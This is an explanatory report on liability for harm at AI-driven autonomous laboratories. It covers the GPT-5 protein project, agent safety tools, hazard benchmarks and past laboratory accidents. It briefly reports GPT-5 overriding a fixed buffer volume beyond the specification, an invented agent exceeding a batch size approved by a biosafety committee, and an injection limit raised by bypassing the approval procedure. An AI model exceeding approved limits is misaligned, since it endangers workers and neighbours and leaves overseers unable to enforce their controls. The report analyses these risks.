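# Responsibility for Harm Caused by Autonomous Laboratories

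## What an autonomous laboratory is and who stands behind one

An autonomous laboratory, which many researchers call a self-driving laboratory, is one where software selects experiments, machines perform them, and the results shape the next choice. Chemists use these laboratories to look for battery materials, and biologists use them to screen drugs or find cheaper ways of making proteins, sometimes overnight with nobody in the room. Like any laboratory, they can spoil material, hurt people or release something dangerous. When an ordinary laboratory causes harm, the people who chose and performed the experiment are an obvious place to start in deciding who is responsible. The starting point is less obvious in an autonomous laboratory, because the robots and the software may belong to different companies, and the scientist who ordered the work may have been away when the software made the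 choice that led to the harm.

The idea of an autonomous laboratory is about two decades old. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces it to two machines, Adam and Eve. Adam studied yeast genes. It chose experiments to distinguish between several competing hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Eve did something similar for early drug discovery, using the results of one set of tests to choose which compounds to test next. King's criterion for the modern term is that choosing experiments and interpreting them must form a closed loop, so laboratory robots without that loop are only automation.

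### The working cycle

An autonomous laboratory works in a loop that runs from a goal to a choice of experiment, then to machine commands, execution, measurement and the next choice. A project that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks made public in February 2026 shows each step. Ginkgo runs a cloud laboratory in Boston, an automated laboratory that performs experiments for remote customers. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells, by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-open cells (the lysate) and many chemicals.

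In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a project in which people set the goal and GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, chose the experiments. The goal was to produce a standard fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. GPT-5 wrote recipes to be tested in plastic plates with 384 tiny wells, with 78 recipes on each plate and four copies of each recipe. A checking program rejected any design that called for unavailable ingredients or for volumes outside the permitted range, and other software turned the remaining designs into commands for Ginkgo's machines. The machines mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm (usually for 20 hours) and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 then received the measurements, wrote its interpretation in a notebook entry and designed the next round.

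Six rounds of experiments over six months lowered the cost of cell-free protein synthesis from $698 a gram, the lowest previously published figure, to $422. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 reaction compositions on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues attribute 29,527 compositions on 480 plates to GPT-5's own designs over the six rounds, so the larger figure evidently includes other runs from the project.

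People did much more than set the goal. Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol that the robots followed, and GPT-5 could only vary the recipes inside them. Staff also prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. When copies of the same recipe gave scattered results, staff diluted some of the stock solutions so that the dispensers could measure them more accurately. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and they improved the DNA and the lysate partway through. In an interview for *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty said that people chose the objective and the guardrails, GPT-5 worked out the details of the design, and the laboratory carried it out.

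But even the credit is hard to divide. The biggest improvement came in the round when GPT-5 first had the internet, data-analysis tools and a rival laboratory's paper describing the record it was trying to beat. The better DNA and lysate were also introduced in that round. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the gain, and anyone assigning blame for a failure would have the same difficulty.

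Two of the 480 plates had basic design faults, which the team discovered only after the robots had run them. On one plate, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received more than the 20 microlitres that the specification allowed. The checking program did not detect this, and the team later added a rule. On the other plate, an error in converting nanolitres to microlitres left the wells with nothing but two sugars. The failure rate was low, and only two plates were wasted. But the overfilled wells show that the people running a laboratory may be relying on a limit that no program enforces.

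### How much the software decides

A robot that repeats a prewritten protocol is not autonomous in this sense, however fast it works. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* gives the example of drug screening systems that can test millions of compounds against one well-specified assay. If such a system goes wrong, investigators would trace the cause to the protocol, the machine or whoever loaded it.

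The situation is different when software picks the experiments, even within limits that people have set. GPT-5's protein work is one example. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes another, a chemistry campaign in which an agent decided which samples to put through an analytical instrument. An agent here is an AI system that plans experiments and sends commands to the equipment. A researcher first approved the objective, the method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells the agent could sample. After that, the agent needed no sign-off. In its longest stretch without a message from a researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

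The limits in that campaign mostly held. When the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled it to act, the software blocked it. But about twenty minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval procedure. The campaign used exactly 20 injections in the end, and Liu and colleagues report the episode as a limitation of their design. The same bypass would be more serious if the samples contained a pathogen.

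Some newer agents write the protocols too. AutoLabs, an agent from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, turns a scientist's description of an experiment into step-by-step instructions for a robot. The agent in *LabApprentice* (2026) keeps the robot code it writes and revises that code on a real bench, so the robot could run instructions that no person has read.

Reading a laboratory robot's code might not show whether it is safe to run. Delley, Coller and colleagues at Google (2026) point out in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* that valid code can still be physically wrong, because its safety depends on the state of the bench at that moment, such as whether a well still has liquid in it or a plate still has its lid on. They therefore use a digital twin, a running software model of the bench, and every block of commands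 must succeed on it before the robot moves. Such a model can only catch the kinds of error that somebody has built it to detect. Theirs stopped an agent from lowering eight pipette tips, spanning 72.0 millimetres, into a trough 71.2 millimetres long. It did not catch a dilution in which the tips pressed against the bottom of the wells and carried over nearly 70% of the dye at each step instead of half. The agent suggested poor mixing as the cause, and a person worked out the physical cause from the video.

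Ginkgo Bioworks sorts laboratories into six levels, from 0 (everything by hand) to 5. Up to level 3, people plan the experiments, though at level 3 they can give the plan in ordinary language. At level 4, people set a direction and the agent plans the experiments. Level 5 is the same, except that the laboratory can run almost any experiment in its field, so no further decisions move from people to machines. The protein project doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because GPT-5 planned the experiments, as at level 4, but staff wrote the protocols, as at level 2. The level is therefore a rough guide to responsibility at best, and it is more useful to know which person or machine decided the detail that went wrong.

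A laboratory's level of autonomy matters when deciding how much risk to accept in a shared building. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which proposes a similar scale for large national research facilities, treats full autonomy as an unacceptable operational risk there because failures are expensive and users' experiments vary so much. The experiments run in a cloud laboratory vary in a similar way.

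### The parties

| Party | Its part in the work | A mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs the building, equipment and staff | Leaves nobody on call at night |
| Agent developer | Builds the agent, often on another company's AI model | Sets the software's limits too wide |
| Model provider | Supplies the underlying AI model | Releases a model that ignores instructions |
| Robot maker | Makes the robots and their sensors | Sells a sensor that misses things |
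| Customer institution | Orders the experiments, as a university or company | Fails to pass on the terms of an approval |
| Principal investigator | Is the scientist formally in charge of the project | Does not check what the agent plans to do |
| Staff | Load, maintain and restart the machines | Ignore an alarm |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. In the protein project, Ginkgo was the operator, while OpenAI supplied the model and worked with Ginkgo to connect it to the laboratory. More organisations were involved at PNNL. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), its staff built AutoLabs on an OpenAI model to drive a robot from Unchained Labs, and Battelle operates PNNL as a whole for the US Department of Energy.

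Common standards may lengthen such chains by making it easier to connect one firm's agent to another firm's machine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released an early version of one, the Model Hardware Standard. Its driver software gives an agent a file describing each device, including the safety limits that will apply, and draws on plain-language notes from the device's user. A wrong note from the customer or the operator could therefore misdirect an agent that a third firm built. Anthropic also says that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. For example, researchers at the drug company Genentech had to explain to it that foam in their protein samples was a physical fault and not a software bug.

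The people at risk include some who have no connection with the experiment. Ginkgo's Boston laboratory does pharmaceutical, agricultural and government work in one room, where a track carries material between robots. The reporter for Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) watched a dish of live cells go by. Supervision can be limited at night. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new materials, a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the robots and alerts a sleeping graduate student, who can log in from bed and try to fix the problem, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The alerts cover only faults that the machines detect.

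The table leaves out the agent because the agent has no legal personality and owns nothing, so a court cannot fine it and a victim cannot collect damages from it.

### Harms, and what it means to answer for them

Contamination happens when unwanted material gets into samples or equipment and spoils them. Injury is bodily harm, including infection. A release is the escape of a hazardous substance or organism from containment. A single leak can cause all three, and they tend to affect different people. Other customers lose samples, workers get hurt, and a release can reach neighbours who didn't know the laboratory was there. Contamination may also go unnoticed for some time. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists it with sample mix-ups and silent failures (faults that set off no alarm) as persistent problems in biological experiments.

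When people say that someone should "answer" for an accident, they may mean blame, punishment or payment. Blame is a judgement that someone acted badly. Punishment comes from someone with authority, such as a regulator who imposes a fine or a funder who stops a grant. Payment means compensating victims for their losses. One often happens without the others. An insurer pays without having done anything wrong, a fine usually goes to the government and doesn't help the victim, and a scientist can take all the blame in the newspapers without paying anything. An accountability gap exists when nobody in practice has to answer for a harm, or for some share of it.

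Most claims for payment turn on a few legal ideas, whose details vary between countries and between American states.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone the defendant owed a duty of care. The claimant has to show what a careful laboratory or software firm would have done and that the defendant did less. The accident alone is usually not enough, because a laboratory can take every sensible precaution and still have a leak.

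Under strict liability, a defendant cannot avoid liability by proving that it was careful, but the claimant must still connect the harm to the defendant's activity or product. Courts and legislatures reserve strict liability for particular situations, and the textbook example is blasting with explosives.

Both require causation. A court will normally ask whether the harm would have happened without what the defendant did. If so, the claim usually fails. If not, the court then asks whether the connection is close enough to justify liability, which often depends on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of harm. In a civil case, the claimant generally has to show that their account is more likely true than not.

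### An invented case

The following accident is invented, and so are the sums of money.

A research group at an American university hires a cloud laboratory to grow and test a bacterium of moderate risk, which laboratories usually handle at biosafety level 2 on a containment scale from 1 (the lightest) to 4. The university's Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) has approved the work up to a certain batch size. Such committees approve and monitor biological research at US institutions under rules from the National Institutes of Health. A small software firm built the cloud laboratory's agent on a large company's AI model.

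One night the agent raises the batch size above what the committee approved. The new size is within the software's limits, so the software doesn't block the change or alert anyone. Later that night, a robot's sensor fails to detect an uncapped tube, the robot keeps working, and the bacterium escapes.

The escape spoils another customer's samples, worth $0.4 million. A technician at the laboratory catches the infection and suffers $0.6 million in treatment costs, lost earnings and other harm. Three people in a neighbouring clinic also fall ill, and their losses come to $3 million. The losses total $4 million, three-quarters of which fall on people with no connection to the laboratory.

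No one in the story meant any harm, and we don't know whether a batch of the approved size would also have escaped, since the sensor might have missed the open tube regardless of how much it held.

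## What has gone wrong in automated and self-driving laboratories

The documented failures of autonomous laboratories are much milder than the invented leak. Robots have jammed, broken equipment and spilled samples, and software has misread measurements. Much of what outsiders know about these faults comes from the laboratories' own researchers, who described them while building safety software or after other scientists had challenged their results.

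### Broken doors at the Hein Lab

The Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, uses a robot arm to carry glass vials between devices, one of which dispenses powder behind a glass door. Researchers control the arm and the devices with short programs, and the door has broken more than once because a programmer left out the line that opens it. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues report these breakages in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*. They add that if a program omits the line that collects a filled vial, the arm will bring in the next vial and knock it against the first. One of the lab's researchers also told them about driving an arm into nearby equipment.

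Human error caused the broken doors, since a person wrote each program and the machines carried it out. But an agent that writes its own commands could leave out the same line, and the limits built into each device wouldn't necessarily prevent the damage. Those limits can keep a hotplate from going above a set temperature or an arm from driving into the floor, but the arm could still hit another arm because its built-in software covers only its own movements.

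In 2024, the team presented a remedy called RABIT, which checks every command before a device receives it. For each action, RABIT stores the conditions that must hold beforehand and the state that should follow. For example, a device's door must be open before an arm reaches inside. If a condition isn't met, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. When a command would move an arm, a simulator can also check the path for obstacles. After the command runs, RABIT reads the status of every device and stops the experiment if anything differs from the expected state.

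The team drew its rules from three months of recorded commands, the lab's existing programs and conversations with its researchers. Eleven should suit most laboratories, including one that keeps settings such as temperature and stirring speed below a preset limit. Another four are specific to the Hein Lab, and one of them requires a vial to have its stopper on before it goes into the centrifuge.

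Wattoo and colleagues first broke each rule on purpose, and RABIT caught every violation. They then had a collaborator alter working programs as an inexperienced programmer might, and ran the altered programs on a mock-up of the lab with two cheap arms and cardboard or toy devices. RABIT caught 8 of the 16 dangerous changes. Improvements raised that to 12, and adding the simulator raised it to 13, or 81%. There were no false alarms at any stage. The team warns against reading the 81% as the share of errors that RABIT would catch in everyday use. The table shows the results after the improvements but before the simulator was added.

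| Worst damage the change could do | Changes tried | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to walls, the platform or cheap objects nearby | 6 | 4 |
| Damage to expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

RABIT did best where the equipment was most expensive. The scale doesn't include injury to people, and RABIT doesn't account for anyone standing nearby, although the Hein Lab's researchers had asked for protection against robot arms hitting people.

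One of the changes that RABIT missed made the two arms on the mock-up collide. The altered program sent one arm close to where the other was waiting, and no alarm sounded. Each arm measured its position in its own coordinates, and when the team converted both to a shared system, the calculated positions were off by 3 centimetres on average. The team settled for keeping the arms apart, either by parking one while the other moves or by putting a virtual wall between them.

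In another test, the arm never picked up its vial and went through the rest of the experiment with an empty gripper. RABIT could not detect this because the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored it. The same weakness would matter in the invented case. RABIT has a rule about stoppers, but it infers a vial's state mainly from past commands. If a cap fell off, RABIT would probably still list the vial as closed.

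The rule on preset limits can fail in a different way, if somebody enters the wrong limit. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the lab's equipment to RABIT, and the team needed about four more hours to correct the entries. One entry gave a location with a minus sign instead of a plus. If someone had typed in a batch size larger than the biosafety committee had approved, RABIT would have enforced the wrong number.

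Stopping the robot isn't always safe either. Wattoo and colleagues point out that an arm might halt while holding a volatile substance, and a person could bump into it. The Berlinguette Lab at the same university, which they also visited, had stopped using its safety sensors because the sensors could malfunction or give frequent false alarms. That may be sensible, but the laboratory would have to explain the decision after an accident.

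### Unnoticed spills and a corrected paper

The A-Lab in Berkeley relies on its night-time alerts because the robots cannot always reset themselves after a jam or a spill. Work also stops when a starting ingredient runs out. Scientific American mentions no injury from these stoppages, which mostly waste time and material.

A spill that no machine detects is more worrying. *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes mobile robots that travel between laboratory stations and generally carry on as if everything were going to plan, so a robot may drop a vial and continue. Its laser scanner can help it avoid large obstacles but won't detect a vial, a contaminated glove or a puddle on the floor. *PREVENT* warns that a badly capped vial could expose researchers to toxic material.

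Their own system adds cameras and a gas sensor. It checks the floor ahead of a moving robot and inspects a station before the arm touches anything there. If it classes a hazard as unsafe, the robot waits for a person's permission to continue. In simulated risk scenarios the system missed nothing and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle hazards that nobody thought to simulate. The gas sensor responds to chemical vapours, so it would be of little use for detecting a spilled bacterial culture.

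The A-Lab's best-known failure was an error in its results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the laboratory had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Its robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the products scattered X-rays. Machine-learning models identified the products by comparing these patterns with those predicted for the target materials. Other scientists doubted some of the identifications and questioned whether the materials were new.

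The *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, which *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates to 2026, addresses both doubts. The team removed one compound because it had mistakenly been in the models' training data. A manual check confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 claimed successes. The other four were inconclusive because their X-ray patterns could also have come from known materials. On novelty, the team explained that it had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science".

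The software was too confident about four materials, and people chose the misleading word "novel". Sixteen human authors signed the correction, including the part about the software's mistakes. Nobody was injured, but a company that had planned a product around one of the four doubtful materials could have lost money. A customer who buys results from a cloud laboratory takes a similar risk.

### The search for a serious accident

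A search of news coverage found no reports of an injury, fire or release at a self-driving or cloud laboratory. The search did not cover safety agencies' records or incident databases, so it does not rule out such accidents. Even a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence that these laboratories are safe.

Few autonomous laboratories have existed, so there have been few opportunities for accidents. Scientific American calls the A-Lab "one of a few sites" where this way of working is taking shape. As a hypothetical example, if 30 autonomous laboratories had each run for three years, with a one-in-30 chance of a serious accident at each laboratory each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no serious accidents at all. At the same rate, 300 laboratories would have about ten serious accidents a year.

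The materials have often been relatively harmless, too. The A-Lab works in open air, and for the 2023 campaign Szymanski and colleagues chose only targets they did not expect to react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water. Ginkgo's protein experiments involved no living cells. Neither record is much evidence of how safe a laboratory would be if it grew pathogens or handled explosive chemicals. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues that safety needs more attention as these laboratories take on a wider range of chemical processes, because possible accidents range from near misses to catastrophic failures.

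American employers must notify the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, when an accident at work kills an employee or puts one in hospital. They generally don't have to report that a robot dropped a vial if nobody was hurt. Near misses are most likely to reveal a problem early, but a laboratory that sells its services has a commercial reason not to disclose them. The Hein Lab's broken doors are publicly known because researchers there wanted to write about preventing them.

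### Injuries from industrial robots

Factories have used robot arms for much longer, and their accident records show one way a laboratory robot could hurt someone. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in an online accident register, describes a 63-year-old worker who went into a robot cell, the enclosed area where the machines move, to adjust a sensor in March 2018. The worker asked the operator to restart the equipment and watched three robots complete two cycles without trouble. During the third cycle the worker stepped into one robot's space. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull.

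In the other case, from February 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door, and a robot arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* relies on an OSHA accident record for this account. An interlock normally prevents a machine from running while its door is open, so closing the door from the inside may have removed that protection. Both accounts describe what happened without establishing who was at fault.

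Both people were trying to fix something within reach of a robot arm. Autonomous laboratories still need people for that work, and two features could make it more dangerous. First, an agent may choose the next experiment, so the arm's earlier movements are a poorer guide to where it will go. The factory worker who died, by contrast, had reason to expect the third cycle to resemble the first two. Second, with remote control, someone at home could restart a robot without knowing that a colleague is beside it.

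The comparison with factory robots has limits, because many laboratory arms are smaller and some can detect when they hit something unexpected. A blow from one may do less damage, although the arm may be carrying something toxic or infectious.

### How well software recognises a hazard

Several research teams have tested whether software can recognise danger, which matters if people are to rely on an agent or a robot at night. The teams measured quite different abilities.

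In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested AI models with questions about laboratory safety. No model scored above 70% on identifying the hazards in a described situation. The team worries that fluent answers create an "illusion of understanding" and lead researchers to trust the models too much. The models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models know.

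A robot also has to detect hazards. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 164 laboratory tasks, using pictures from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The models answered multiple-choice questions about each scene. In a second, more open test, they had to find the unsafe features themselves, explain the danger and plan what to do. Sometimes the right plan was to stop and call a person, or to refuse the task.

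OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 76.4% on the multiple-choice questions and 53.7% on the open test, while people scored 92.0% and 87.3%. Across all the models, scores were on average 32% lower on the open test. The open test is closer to real laboratory work, because a robot isn't given a list of possible hazards during an experiment. The comparison is complicated because GPT-5.2 itself generated many of the candidate tasks from examples that people wrote, and because newer models have come out since Sun and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

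The vision models tested in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) judged hazards well from a written description of the scene, but much less well from the image alone. They seem to have more difficulty detecting what is in a scene than judging whether it is dangerous. That fits the invented accident. An agent might correctly classify an uncapped tube of bacteria as dangerous and still let the robot continue because it has no information that the cap is missing.

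*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, also called Chemist Eye, that monitors the room around the robots. It uses stations with ordinary, depth and infrared cameras to check for fires, people without protective equipment and people who may have collapsed. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, recommends a response. The system can then sound a warning, message staff or try to steer mobile robots away from a fire, because their lithium batteries could make it worse.

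Chemist Eye was 88% accurate at spotting possible hazards and 95% accurate at deciding what to do, on data from a real laboratory with three mobile robots. It therefore misjudged roughly one case in eight when looking for hazards. A laboratory might accept that error rate in an additional safety monitor, but not in its only one. Neither figure measures whether the system would notice a small leak inside a machine.

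Even an agent that understands the situation has to get the robot to act correctly. *Labference* (2026) tested this with a hazard-free simulated weighing task. A sample was already on the scale, and the robot had to add whichever of four standard weights would bring the total to a target. *Labference* recorded separately whether the robot chose the right weight and whether it completed the task.

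Two robot-control models, trained to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, ran 50 trials each. They chose the right weight in only 20% and 18% of trials and completed the task in 16% and 8%. In one failure, the robot added 100 grams when the scale read 170 grams and the target was 180. A system driven by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten of its trials but completed only eight. In the other two, weights slipped or fell from the gripper. The trial conditions differed, so the percentages aren't a fair comparison of the systems.

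An overall success rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure, which an investigator would approach differently. The investigator would start with the model and the people who trained it if the model made a wrong choice, but a dropped weight would more likely be the fault of the gripper or the software controlling its movements.

*Labference* also found that the GPT-driven system needed about 30 minutes of computing for every 50 seconds of movement. The simulator paused while the model worked, but a real spill would keep spreading during that time.

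## Who answered for past laboratory accidents

No serious accident at an autonomous laboratory has come to light, so the nearest evidence is what happened after accidents in ordinary ones. Three of the best-documented accidents injured researchers at American universities, and three more released dangerous microbes in Britain and China. These six are a skewed sample, because people write more about accidents that end in a prosecution, a lawsuit or an official inquiry than about those for which nobody answered.

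### The fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was drawing tert-butyllithium into a plastic syringe. The liquid ignites on contact with air. The syringe came apart, and her sweater caught fire. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

Sangji was doing the procedure for only the second time, and on a much larger scale than before, the journalist Jyllian Kemsley said in NIGMS's webinar *Developing a Culture of Safety in Biomedical Research Training* (2020). Sangji had instructions to ask a more senior researcher for help, but that researcher later told investigators he couldn't remember what he had said to her. *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an internal inspection had found people working without lab coats two months before the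 fire.

California's workplace safety regulator fined UCLA $31,875 in May 2009 for poor training and missing protective equipment. UCLA paid in full but also appealed. The Daily Bruin (2009) reported that the university wanted to stop anyone from using the citations against it in later proceedings. The regulator later added $67,720 in fines, which UCLA also said it would contest.

In December 2011, prosecutors brought felony charges against the university's governing board, the Regents, and against Patrick Harran, the chemistry professor who ran the laboratory. They accused both of wilfully breaking safety standards. It was probably the first American criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory.

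In July 2012, prosecutors dropped the charges against the Regents in return for safety improvements and a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name (Daily Bruin, *DA reaches settlement with UC Regents in UCLA lab fire case*, 2012). Harran, who faced up to four and a half years in prison, refused any plea bargain that carried a conviction. In June 2014 he signed a deferred-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charges if he taught chemistry to inner-city students for five summers, did 800 hours of community service and paid $10,000 to a burn centre.

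Harran admitted no wrongdoing but acknowledged in court that he was "ultimately responsible for the safety of personnel", according to the Associated Press' *Settlement in case of UCLA chemist in fatal fire*. In September 2018, almost ten years after the fire, a judge dismissed the case nine months early over the prosecutors' objection, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

The legal defence cost far more than the penalties. *UCLA's legal fees in fatal lab fire case neared $4.5 million* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports, from billing records obtained from the university, that defending Harran cost about $3.1 million and defending the Regents nearly $1.3 million. The university paid for both from its self-insurance fund. The total was about 140 times the first fine. UCLA told Chemistry World that it had also spent more than $20 million on laboratory safety since the accident. None of this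 money compensated Sangji's family, and her sister called the sanctions "barely a slap on the wrist".

No jury decided who was to blame. Harran and UCLA argued that Sangji was an experienced chemist who knew the procedure and had chosen not to wear protective gear. That argument would be harder to make in an autonomous laboratory, where the injured person might have had no part in planning or performing the experiment.

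### The explosion at Texas Tech

In January 2010, Preston Brown, a graduate student at Texas Tech University, and a first-year student he was training made about 10 grams of an explosive nickel compound, although the limit was supposed to be 100 milligrams. Brown wanted a single batch large enough for all the tests because he worried that small batches would differ. Half of the batch detonated while he was stirring it in a mortar, and he lost three fingers and injured an eye.

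Of these accidents, this one is most like the invented case, which also involved an oversized batch. Kemsley (2010), in *Texas Tech Lessons*, reports that Brown's supervisor had told the students about the 100-milligram limit but never checked how much they made. But none of the students interviewed by federal investigators knew of a strict limit, and they thought 200 to 300 milligrams was acceptable.

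The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that studies chemical accidents and recommends changes but does not issue fines, investigated the explosion. Its report, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, describes failures at every level of the university. No written rule required students to consult a professor before scaling up. Safety inspectors could report violations but could not close a laboratory, and no specific person was accountable for enforcing the university's chemical safety plan. About three years earlier, another student in the same research groups had made 30 grams of an explosive by mixing up units. Brown was there when the professor found out and divided the material into safer amounts, but nobody reported the incident outside the groups.

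Taylor Eighmy, the university's vice president for research, told Kemsley that Brown had been careless and that the safety culture had been too weak. OSHA, the federal safety agency, had not investigated by August 2010, and its rules did not cover employees of public universities in Texas. The Board closed its case five years after the explosion, once it had accepted the university's changes, according to the Associated Press's *Feds accept changes at Texas Tech after 2010 lab explosion*.

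The consequence researchers felt most was a halt to their work. The Department of Homeland Security was funding explosives research at several universities, and after the accident all of the universities agreed to stop it until independent experts had reviewed their safety procedures. The pause lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. The department included safety conditions in its later agreements.

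Kemsley's account mentions no compensation for Brown. In the 2020 webinar, she said that graduate students generally cannot claim workers' compensation and may have to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars in medical bills themselves.

Eighmy could put part of the blame on a student. If an AI agent had scaled up the batch instead, investigators would probably have asked sooner why the 100-milligram limit was not in the software.

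### The explosion in Hawaii

Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hawaii, lost her right arm in March 2016 when a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded. She was preparing the gases as food for bacteria. *Civil suit filed against University of Hawaii for lab explosion* (Kemsley, 2017) reports that the 49-litre tank was designed for compressed air and was not grounded. Outside investigators concluded that a static discharge had most likely ignited the mixture. The laboratory had continued working after an earlier static shock caused a small explosion inside a smaller tank.

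The state regulator fined the university $115,500 and later settled for $69,300. In January 2017, Ekins-Coward and her wife sued the university, the principal investigator and the director of the institute where she worked.

The dispute that followed was largely about whether Ekins-Coward had been an employee. American workers' compensation pays for injuries at work without proof of fault, but in exchange the employee generally cannot sue the employer. According to her lawyers, the university told her wife two days after the explosion that Ekins-Coward did not qualify for workers' compensation. The university later argued in court that it was her only remedy. Civil Beat's *Can a Woman Who Lost Her Arm in a Lab Explosion* (2018) reports both positions and that the university's insurer had by then paid nearly $43,000 for her medical care.

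Ekins-Coward eventually won a ruling that she had not been an employee, helped by documents the university had required her to sign saying so. The university appealed, but the two sides agreed to drop the appeal in November 2024, according to an order in the Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals' *Ekins-Coward vs. University of Hawaii* (2024). Her claim settled for about $6.7 million. Her lawyers announced the settlement in June 2025 in Stewarts' *UK national who sustained upper limb amputation following workplace injury in Hawaii* (2025), and Buntz dates it to 2024.

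The $43,000 covered only her medical bills up to 2018, so workers' compensation might eventually have paid more. Her lawyers still thought the scheme would have been "woefully inadequate". The technician in the invented case works for the laboratory and could face the same restriction on suing, though a visiting scientist with the same infection might not.

### Ruined samples

Accidents that destroy only samples attract less official attention, even when the losses are large. Buntz describes a freezer failure at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden over Christmas 2023. The liquid nitrogen supply stopped, nobody noticed for five days, and about 47,100 samples were lost, at an estimated cost of tens of millions of dollars. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, a cleaner silenced an annoying alarm by switching off a circuit breaker, which destroyed 25 years of cell research. Neither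 loss led to a fine or criminal charges.

Rensselaer sued the cleaning company for more than $1 million. Both institutions lost material from their own freezers, but a cloud laboratory would lose its customers' material, and the laboratory would be the obvious party for them to sue.

### Smallpox in Birmingham

In the summer of 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died. The last known natural case had been in Somalia the year before, so suspicion immediately fell on the university's smallpox laboratory, one floor below where she worked. Henry Bedson, the professor who ran it, took his own life while she was ill.

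An official inquiry led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter concluded that the virus had probably travelled up through a service duct. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the university. The defence brought expert evidence against the duct theory, and in 1979 the magistrates acquitted the university. The laboratory was the obvious source, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the prosecution could not show how the virus had reached Parker.

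The acquittal did not rule out compensation. Parker's trade union had made a claim for damages, and in 1981 her husband received £25,000.

### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on a farm in Surrey, England. Three miles away, the Institute for Animal Health, a research centre, and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer, both worked with the virus at a shared site in Pirbright. The virus had escaped through a broken drain that carried waste from both. Official investigators noted that the two organisations disagreed about who was responsible for maintaining the drain. The local council did not prosecute anyone because it lacked evidence.

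Fourteen farmers sued both organisations and the government department that licensed the site. Seven had lost animals because officials slaughtered every herd with a confirmed or suspected infection. The other seven had lost no animals to the cull but had lost money when the government restricted livestock movements and banned exports to the rest of the European Union.

The farmers with slaughtered herds recovered everything they had claimed. A High Court judge later described the negotiations in a ruling on legal costs, *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors* (2009). In August 2008, the institute and Merial offered to pay these farmers' losses "on a joint and several basis", meaning a farmer could collect the whole sum from either. They would not admit liability. The farmers wanted an admission and sued in October. In December, the lawyers for the institute and Merial explained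 that each defendant thought one of the others was liable, if anyone was, so none of them would ever admit it. The farmers settled in February 2009, about 18 months after the outbreak.

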